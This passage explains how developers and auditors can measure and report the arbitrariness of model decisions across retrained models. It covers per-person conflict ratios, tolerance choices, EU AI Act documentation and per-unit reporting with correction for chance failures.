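To show how much depends on chance, a developer has to train the model several times and report the share of decisions that change on average and in every run. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose calculating a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of comparably accurate models that give the less common answer. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. They also propose reporting the share of people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level. They argue that such figures could help providers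 comply with the EU AI Act, which requires them to document the accuracy of high-risk systems for specific persons as well as overall. A lender could also refer the applicants with the highest ratios to a member of staff.

The choice of models affects these figures. Frohnapfel and colleagues found far more disagreement when they drew a fresh training sample for each model than when they retrained on the same data with different settings. Long and colleagues kept their training data fixed, so they may have understated the problem. But Frohnapfel and colleagues counted models as comparable even if they were up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, which is generous. A developer should state this tolerance, because a wider one will make decisions about more people look arbitrary.

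Finally, the report should give results for each unit where people make decisions, such as a job, a hospital or a benefits office, at the threshold used there. Small units will have wide margins of error, and an auditor who tests hundreds of them has to correct for chance failures, as Bommasani and colleagues did. Counting changed decisions also requires the developer to keep the original model and run it on the same people as the new one.
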